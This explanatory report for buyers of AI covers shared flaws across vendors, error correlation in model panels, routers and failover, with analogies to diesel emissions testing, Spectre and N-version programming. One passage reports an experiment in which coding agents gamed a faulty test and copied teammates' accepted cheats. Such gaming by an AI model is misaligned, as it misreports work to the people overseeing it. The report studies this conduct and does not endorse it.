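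A buyer can also compare a model's reasoning with its final answer. In the oncology study, every model sometimes mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning and then gave a different answer. This happened on 3.1% of items for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. Zhang and colleagues needed the answer key to identify these cases, but a buyer without it could still notice that the reasoning and the answer don't match.

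Consistency checks are good at finding errors that vary from one answer to the next, but they miss any error that a model makes every time. A falsehood that a model learned in training will probably appear however the question is worded, and Ding's repeated questioning of GPT-4.1 showed how often a consistent answer is wrong.

Tests that change a detail of the input and check whether the answer changes can raise false alarms. Changing a patient's name from Peter to Maria may change the correct dose if the model infers that the patient is a woman. Somebody who knows the subject has to decide which changes should not affect the answer.

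### Older tools and work done without AI

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found a famous fault by comparing a new machine with older ones, without needing a flawless chip from a rival or knowing the right answer in advance. In June 1994, soon after adding a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor to the group he used for prime number calculations, he noticed that some results did not match. He spent months ruling out errors in his own program and other hardware. By October he had traced the problem to the Pentium, which divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. Machines with the older 486 processor divided them correctly.

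Buyers can also compare a model with an earlier version, and the newer version is not always better. In the oncology study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 16% of the guideline questions correctly, down from 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older model stopped to ask for more evidence 155 times, and the newer one 4 times. The newer model went ahead 158 times when the guideline called for stopping, up from 56 for the older one. A hospital that upgraded automatically because the newer model ranked higher on general benchmarks would have missed this change.

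To find a flaw that all AI models have always had, buyers have to compare AI work with work done without AI. The simplest way is to send a random share of cases, perhaps one in ten, through the old process and compare the outcomes. The selection should be random because staff who choose the cases themselves will tend to keep the difficult ones for the old process, which makes the AI look better than it is.

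Comparing the AI's error rate with that of staff can take thousands of cases. If staff make a mistake in 3% of cases and the AI in 4%, a firm needs about 5,400 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An insurer that handles a million claims a year can do this easily, but a small law firm can't.

Even a few disagreements between the two processes are useful, though they don't show which process is wrong. The old process can also share the fault, for example if the model learned from records that staff produced using the same mistaken rule. A buyer can make the comparison only while the old process is still in use.

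### Records of what went wrong

Incident records work best when someone has a reason to check the AI's output. In court, for example, opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of court decisions about invented material, which held several hundred cases by late 2025. The tools involved came from several vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

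To find shared flaws, an analyst has to group reports of AI failures by what went wrong instead of by company. A buyer can also turn each report about another vendor into a test. If vendor A's agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files, a firm that uses vendor B can give B's agent the same instruction on a copy of its files. Kelly and colleagues similarly collected widely publicized mistakes and wrote new questions of the same kind.

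The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a fault is. Suppose vendor A's product has 60 reports from 60 million tasks and vendor B's has 10 from 5 million. A has six times as many reports, but B's rate is twice as high, at 2 per million tasks. Vendors can calculate these rates because they know how many tasks their models perform, but outsiders usually don't have that number.

A more serious limit is that people only report faults they notice, so an empty record could mean that the flaw is rare or that nobody can see it. Even a complete record can't prevent the first incident.

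### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

Other industries have had flaws that nearly every company shared, and outsiders sometimes found them long after the products went on sale. Diesel engines, for example, produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Until 2017, European regulators approved new car models by measuring their exhaust in a laboratory, on a fixed driving cycle at mild temperatures. Makers across the industry sold diesel cars that met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road.

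In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly met the limit. US regulators pursued the discrepancy, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and turned up the exhaust controls during the test. The software was in about 11 million cars.

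Volkswagen used the cheating software, but other makers' diesel cars also had high emissions. In 2014 the same research group reported that the emissions of 15 modern diesel cars averaged about seven times the European limit on the road. In April 2016 the UK government published tests of 37 popular diesel cars from many makers. The newest ones averaged 500 milligrams per kilometre on the road, against a limit of 80, and none met the limit. The government found no sign that makers outside the Volkswagen group had used software to recognise the test. Many cars reduced their exhaust cleaning in cold weather, which their makers said was necessary to protect the engine.

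Drivers had no way to notice this, because nitrogen oxides don't affect how a car drives and the people who breathe them are mostly not the car's owner. A buyer who compared official results saw that every car had passed. Measuring emissions on the road took expensive equipment and trained engineers. Drivers had little to gain from paying for those measurements, since stronger exhaust cleaning can use more fuel or more of the fluid that some cars need for it.

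The laboratory results were a kind of ground truth because they compared each car with a legal limit, not with rival cars. They failed because the makers knew the test conditions, which differed from ordinary driving. In September 2017 the European Union began to require road tests for new models. Buyers of AI face a similar problem with published benchmarks, and can reduce it by testing models on their own recent work, which no vendor has seen. Car crash tests have the same weakness if makers design only for the crashes tested.

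### Processors that gave the right answers and leaked secrets

On 3 January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. A malicious program can measure how long the processor takes to fetch different pieces of data, work out which were already in the cache, and so recover passwords or other secrets it has no right to read.

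Meltdown affected most Intel processors made since 1995 and some from other companies. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, so it affected nearly every computer and phone. Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reported the problem to the three companies in June 2017. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and the German firm Cyberus Technology found Meltdown independently, and a group led by the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre.

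For more than two decades, buyers had compared processors by speed, price and power use, and speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions it will need next, was an advantage on all three. The processors' calculations were correct, so checking their results against known answers would not have caught the flaw. Incident records would not have helped either, because attacks that exploit the flaw leave almost no trace in a computer's ordinary logs. A buyer who had switched from Intel to AMD would have avoided Meltdown by luck but would still have been vulnerable to Spectre.

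Processors are supposed to stop one program from reading another's memory, and the researchers found the flaws by looking for ways to make that guarantee fail. A buyer of AI agents can do the same by choosing a rule the agent must never break, such as not sending customers' records outside the company, and paying skilled people to try to make the agent break it. These tests can prove that the rule fails, but not that it always holds.

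A capture-recapture estimate can underestimate how many flaws are left when the teams' searches are not independent. Several teams found the same processor flaws within months of each other, which would have suggested that few were left. But the teams had built on the same earlier research into cache timing. Researchers announced Foreshadow, a related flaw in Intel processors, in August 2018, and another group of related flaws in May 2019.

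## Trials of panels and votes across vendors

A buyer who can't find a flawless vendor can buy from several and combine their models' answers, usually with a panel, in which the models answer the same question and the majority answer is used. Whether a panel beats its members depends on how much their errors overlap.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a jury's majority is more reliable than a single juror. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter has the same chance p of picking the right one, whatever the others pick. With three voters, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

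p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.7, the chance that a majority of three voters is right is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. With nine such voters it is 90%, and with enough voters the majority is almost certain to be right. The theorem requires p to be above one half. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

The theorem also requires independent errors. Nine copies of one model that always answer alike are no better than a single copy. Real panels fall between full independence and full agreement. Suppose nine models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On 10 of the questions they have all learned the same falsehood, and on the other 90 their errors are independent. The majority then gets about 87 right, and adding more models with the same false beliefs can never raise that above 90.

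### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes expresses this loss as a single figure. The average of k independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k. If every pair of measurements has correlation φ, the variance of the average is larger, at σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative:

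n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The statistician Leslie Kish used the formula n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) for surveys, where people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. For a panel of n models, φ is the average pairwise error correlation and n_eff is the effective number of independent models. With nine models and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

| Average error correlation φ | Three models | Nine models | Unlimited models |
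|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The last row uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models of 2026. At that correlation, a panel of any size carries less information than two independent voters.

### Nine judges from seven vendors

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On two of the three data sets, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. On the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each data set supplied 1,000 items, and the ground truth for each item was the most common answer among 100 people.

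| Data set | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Forecast for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the panel beat its best judge by two items in 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other two data sets, a buyer would have done better with the best judge alone.

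Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a buyer needs an answer key to find the best judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so a buyer who picked one at random would on average have done 4.5 percentage points worse than the panel.

All nine models, from seven vendors, were wrong on the same 51 MNLI items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. In about half of those errors, the models wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the right answer on only 16.5% of items, so models from different vendors tended to err toward the same answer.

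The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable than split ones, but far less reliable than a buyer might expect.

Ambiguous sentences could explain some of the overlap, so Kohli checked this using the 100 human answers per item. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group. Any correlation left after the shuffling comes from ambiguity that people also noticed. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

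This control avoids the problem described earlier, in which the models' own failures define what counts as hard. It does not show that a perfect panel would reach the 94% forecast. On the sentences that divided people most, the answer counted as right is only the most popular one, and people don't vote independently either. Kohli estimated that ten people would amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set.

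### Changing the panel and the way of counting

Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Keeping only the best judge from each vendor left seven models equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than before, because the best judges failed on the same items. Two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437, only slightly above the average of 0.389 for models from different vendors. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and the panel less accurate.

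Kohli then replaced the simple majority with other rules. One gave more weight to judges with better records on items whose answers were known, and it reached 72.2% on MNLI, a gain of 0.2 points. Another, the Dawid–Skene method, needs no answer key. It infers each judge's error rate from how often the judges agree, so judges who make the same mistakes can look reliable. It scored 70.7%, below the simple majority. Across four data sets, the stable rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the forecast for independent judges.

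A third rule gave less weight to judges whose errors matched. It closed about 21% of the gap on one data set but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

### Four models that solve the problem separately

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reached a more favourable result than Kohli, whose judges picked from two or three labels. In Liu's experiments, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot each solved a problem without seeing the others' work, and a program counted how many gave the same final answer.

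| Test | Questions | Majority right | Right when all four agree | All four agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 1,000 | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, so a buyer could accept those answers and send the rest to a person. Asking one model repeatedly was less accurate on the AIME 2024 problems, where the majority answer from 32 attempts was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for one attempt by each of the four models.

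Liu asked two of the four models first and asked the others only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem.

The weak results are on science and general knowledge. On GPQA, the four models agreed on only about 26 of the 198 questions, and 6 of those 26 shared answers did not match the answer key. Liu examined all six and found that two were marking errors, where the models had given the right answer in a different form. In the other four, all the models had followed the same convention or shortcut. In one, they took a spectral line to be the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, while the key's answer was the cold gas between stars. In another, they gave a heat of formation per mole, while the key's answer was per gram. A chemist might call that an unclear question rather than a shared flaw.

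The two low majority scores, 37% and 46%, are well below what models of this class usually score on these benchmarks, which suggests that the set-up or the marking lowered them. Liu's distinction between mathematics and science is also not clear-cut, because on a set of 674 olympiad problems the four models agreed on a wrong answer 4.0% of the time, more often than on GPQA.

### Why the same correlation can help or hurt

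Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.47 among the four models, higher than Kohli's 0.391. By the formula above, Liu's panel was equivalent to only 1.7 independent votes, yet agreement was a very good guide to correct answers in mathematics. This is possible because the correlation measures only whether two models are wrong on the same question, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

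Liu's model of a panel separates the two. Let a be the models' average accuracy and let c = 1/φ − 1. The chance that all k models are wrong is

[(1 − a)c / c] × [((1 − a)c + 1) / (c + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)c + k − 1) / (c + k − 1)].

The chance that all k models give the same wrong answer is the chance that they all err multiplied by sᵏ, where s is the chance that a model in error gives the most popular wrong answer. For four models with 90% accuracy and φ = 0.5, so that c = 1, the chance that all err is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.775, or 3.0%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. If s is 0.3, because slips in arithmetic lead to many different numbers, all four agree on a wrong answer 0.02% of the time. If s is 0.9, because all four learned the same convention, they agree on a wrong answer 2.0% of the time.

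A buyer who looks only for disagreement would catch almost all the errors in the first case but miss two thirds of the joint failures in the second. Questions with few possible answers raise s because there are fewer ways to be wrong. This helps explain why Kohli's panel, choosing among two or three labels, did so much worse than Liu's.

Liu concedes that a panel does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. On AIME 2024, removing either the Alibaba model or the DeepSeek model raised the majority vote's accuracy from 70% to 77%.

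### Three models looking for security flaws

A buyer who uses several vendors can pool everything their models find and check each item, instead of having the models vote. Echo, a firm that sells software hardened against attack, tried this in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. All three searched the same three open-source projects for security flaws, using the same software framework.

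IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which reprints Echo's press release, reports that the three models raised 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and code that an attacker could not reach, 121 potential flaws remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

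A vote that kept only findings reported by at least two models would have discarded 100 of the 121 in this search, including real flaws that only the cheapest model, GLM-5.3, had found. Agreement was not a sign that a finding was real, since seven of the eight original findings that all three models raised failed Echo's checks.

Pooling worked because Echo could test a reported flaw without relying on another model's opinion. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo ran automated tests that tried to exploit the 55 findings the models had rated high or critical, and confirmed 31 as high severity. The three searches together cost about $355. Many other tasks have no such test to settle disagreements between models, such as whether a sentence is ambiguous.

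Echo sells a service that runs several models, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It tested only three projects and did not name them because their maintainers hadn't yet fixed the flaws, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

Chance may also explain part of the low overlap. The security firm Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed flaws, and combining a model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most models, according to PentesterLab (2026). A buyer might therefore get some of the benefit of using several vendors by running one vendor's model more than once.

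The models may also differ more in where they look than in what they can recognise. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE, which sells its own flaw-finding system, isolated the code around flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight models found the same flaw. Low overlap in a search of a whole project is therefore weak evidence that the models have different blind spots. Any kind of flaw that none of the models recognises would also be missing from the 121.

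Pooling findings from several vendors shifts work from finding flaws to checking them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. By late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% of those real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, and candidates from a second and third vendor would add to that backlog.

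### Agents that see each other's work

Liu's models worked separately, but agents in a real team often read and build on one another's work, which makes their errors less independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

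OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file that showed what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

At these rates, copying can turn a vote against the buyer. Suppose three agents solve each problem and the firm takes the majority's solution. If each agent independently cheats 7% of the time, cheating solutions win the vote in 1.4% of cases. If each has seen an accepted cheat and cheats 94% of the time, cheating solutions win in 99% of cases.

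Some agents copied a cheat even after it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A teammate's warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than after. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

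Confusion about the rules may explain part of this. The team instructions said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so some may have read it as permission. But most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing a working method matters too.

The experiments provide less evidence about mixed teams, because about 16,000 of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and Vaid did not put different vendors' models in one team. In separate trials, four other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On this task, a buyer could avoid the flaw by choice of vendor. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than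 GPT-5.5, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks or versions.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Keeping panel members apart stops them from copying each other but doesn't make their errors independent. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, the vote among separately written programs mentioned earlier. The method was always expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions.

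Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

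Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from both universities failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Competition similarly removes the faults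 that distinguish AI products.

### The objections to the experiment

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. They said the programming was casual, the problem was small and the acceptance testing was inadequate, and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study, in which identical faults were rare.

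In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any of the critics' studies that had published failure rates. They also wrote that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. One of the critics worked on a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that the programs did not fail independently.

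Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate, though Lyu was one of the original critics.

Neither side's data show that voting is useless. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million inputs, and a vote among three failed about 40 times. A vote among three independent programs would have failed only once or twice. Voting still cut failures about 17-fold, a much larger improvement than Kohli's panel achieved, partly because each program was already right more than 99% of the time.

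Mark Joseph objected that a majority of programs can fail without the system producing a wrong result, as long as they don't fail in similar ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on what happens when the programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which ran two programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed, leaving the crew with safe backup procedures. Swedish railways used two programs for signals and turned the lights red if they disagreed. A buyer who can send disputed AI answers to a person is in a similar position, and benefits from disagreement even when neither model is right.

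Aviation regulators expect critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at failure rates that low. AI panels, by contrast, fail often enough to measure. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 questions, and Liu considers a few hundred questions with known answers enough to predict a panel's accuracy. But those questions have to come from the buyer's own field, because a panel that is almost never unanimously wrong in mathematics may often be unanimously wrong in chemistry.

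## Trials of routing and backup vendors

With a panel, the buyer pays for every model to answer every question. A buyer with accounts at several vendors can spend less by calling only one or two models per question. A router reads the query and picks a model before any model has answered. A cascade sends the query to a cheap model and passes it to a stronger one if the first answer fails a check. With failover, one vendor's model answers every query until it stops responding, and the software then switches to a second vendor's model.

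Price differences make routers and cascades attractive. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and GPT-5-nano at 5 cents.

### Three hazards

A buyer can lose access to a model through an outage or a withdrawal. The model can also have a flaw, either unique to it or shared with rival models. The three arrangements protect against different sets of these problems.

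| Hazard | Failover | Router | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or withdrawal | Covered, unless the backup fails for the same reason | Covered, if the router skips vendors that stop answering | Partly covered, since either model can work alone |
| Own flaw | Not covered | Covered, if the query shows which model will fail | Covered for the cheap model, if the check notices the error |
| Shared flaw | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

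Failover to a backup vendor doesn't protect against flaws in a model's answers, because the software switches only when it gets an error message or no reply. A wrong answer arrives on time and looks normal, so it doesn't trigger a switch.

### When a vendor's model disappears

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the order to cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access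 to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

For almost three weeks, firms whose software could call only Fable 5 had to rewrite it or wait, while firms with a tested backup could carry on. The order named two models, so an older Claude model might have been enough of a backup this time, but only a second vendor protects a buyer against losing all of one company's products. A future order could still cover the leading models of several US companies at once. A downloaded model that runs on the buyer's own machines is harder to withdraw.

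In *FinGREAT*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 passages, 27 of which were the same for both. A firm that switched from one to the other as a backup would therefore face most of the same errors, plus 8 new ones, and its staff may have learned to watch only for the old ones. Firms need to test a backup themselves before they have to rely on it, and again whenever its vendor changes it.

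Ordinary outages are shorter and more frequent. Suppose each of two vendors is down 0.5% of the time, or about 3.7 hours a month. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about one minute a month. If a tenth of each vendor's downtime comes from a supplier that both use, they are down together for about 23 minutes a month, nearly all of it because of that supplier.

Rival AI vendors share suppliers. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file disrupted Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude for about three hours. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to use computing capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A buyer choosing a backup should therefore ask which cloud region and network company each vendor's service depends on.

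Failover can also cause outages. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had problems, and one theory was that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. If thousands of firms choose the same backup vendor, it will receive all their traffic at once when the first vendor fails.

### The ceiling on routers, votes and cascades

Let β stand for a group's all-wrong rate. On the questions that every model misses, a router has only wrong answers to choose from, and so does a vote or a cascade. Any system that returns one of the models' own answers therefore has an error rate of at least β, and its accuracy cannot exceed

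1 − β.

A perfect router, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, reaches this ceiling exactly. If the best single model has accuracy a, any such system can add at most (1 − β) − a, which is the share of questions that the best model misses and at least one other model gets right.

Chen measured the ceiling for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hard set came from the ten-option MMLU-Pro test, and the mixed set combined four easier benchmarks.

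| | Hard set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 480 |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 0.850 | 0.923 |
| Questions that all 15 models missed | 6 | 16 |
| β | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Ceiling, 1 − β | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Largest possible gain | 0.120 | 0.044 |

The two ceilings are almost equal, but the possible gain is nearly three times as large on the hard set, because the best model there misses more questions that other models could answer correctly. A buyer therefore can't judge from a low β alone whether a router is worth having.

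The estimates of β are based on few failures. With 6 failures in 200 questions, the 95% interval runs from 0.011 to 0.064, and two mistakes in the answer key would account for a third of the estimate. On the mixed set, the interval runs from 0.019 to 0.054.

Even so, the lower end of the interval can help a buyer decide whether to build a router. On the hard set β is probably at least 0.011, so a perfect router would score at most 0.989. If the best model's score is 0.850, the gain cannot exceed about 14 percentage points. If that gain would not repay the cost of running a router, the buyer does not need to build one. The calculation needs only the models' answers to a few hundred of the buyer's own questions and a reliable answer key.

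### Why pairwise figures cannot fix β

Many buyers use the pairwise error correlation to decide whether a second vendor is worth paying for. Chen uses an example to prove that this correlation cannot determine β for three or more models. In the example, three models, A, B and C, answer four equally common types of question.

| Type of question | Models that fail in case 1 | Models that fail in case 2 |
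|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model fails on half of the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter. Independent errors would give the same rates, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But in case 1 at least one model is always right, so β is 0 and the ceiling is 100%. In case 2 all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions, so the ceiling is 75%.

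In case 1, a majority vote is wrong on three quarters of the questions, although a perfect router would get every question right. In case 2, the vote gets 75% right, which is the ceiling.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 of the MATH-500 competition problems to see how well pairwise failures predict β, the share of problems that every model misses. All 67 models missed 17 problems, so β was 0.052, with an interval of 0.030 to 0.081. Chen's prediction assumed that all the models respond to one hidden level of difficulty, which follows a bell curve, and set its influence to match how often pairs of models fail together. The predicted β was 0.021, or about 7 problems. A more detailed version that fitted every pair separately gave 0.023.

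The observed rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the ratio at 32 because it used the correlation between right-or-wrong marks instead of the correlation between the hidden scores behind them. Chen corrected the figure and warns others about the mistake.

A simple model explains why the prediction gets worse as a group grows. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently at a rate e. Then m models are all wrong on a share

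β = π + (1 − π)eᵐ.

With π = 5% and e = 10%, one model fails on 14.5% of questions, two fail together on about 6%, and three on about 5.1%. Adding more models can bring β closer to 5% but never below it. The bell-curve calculation has no such floor, so its prediction keeps falling towards zero as models are added. When Chen drew random groups from the 67 models, the prediction was accurate for pairs but increasingly too low as the groups grew.

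### Open questions lower the ceiling

The format of a test affects β strongly. Chen compared mathematics with programming problems and with the science questions in GPQA.

| Test | Models | Questions | All wrong | β | Best model | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 | 0.836 | 0.948 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 | 0.825 | 0.921 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0.846 | 1.000 |

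On GPQA, at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then gave 18 models the same questions without the answer options. Every model failed on 10 of the 79 questions that all 18 answered, so β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, rose from zero to 0.127. Part of the difference comes from lucky guesses on the multiple-choice version.

Five AI judges marked the written answers, and β depends on how strictly they marked. The models all fail on 19 questions if every judge must accept an answer, and on 3 if one judge is enough. Even the lenient figure is above zero, and most buyers ask open questions, so a ceiling measured on multiple-choice tests is probably too high for them.

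### What working routers achieve

A perfect router always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one, but a real router has to choose from the query alone. Chen trained or set up four real routers and tested them on the mixed set with the 15 models. The best scored 0.906 on held-out questions, against 0.901 for the best single model. That is about 9% of the gain a perfect router would bring, and the interval for the gain includes zero. Another router lost more accuracy than a perfect router would have added. A third, GPT-5-mini with a written summary of each model's strengths, sent every query to the best single model and so gained nothing. Chen trained no routers on the 67-model group, so only the perfect router's result is known for that group.

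*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) found more to gain from routing, though it tested eight small models with downloadable weights. For each benchmark, the table gives the best result among the routers a buyer could deploy.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Perfect router | Possible gain | Best real router's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
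| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 2.6 points |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 2.3 points |

The real routers captured between 7.5% and 14.4% of the possible gain. After adjusting for having picked the winner from several candidates, Shihab and colleagues could not confirm that any router beat the best single model.

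Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Routing Plateau*. They compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best remained 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. The routers had learned which models are strong overall, but not which model would succeed on a particular query. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 70%. A router that cannot predict which questions A will miss does best by sending everything to A, so it is no more accurate than A.

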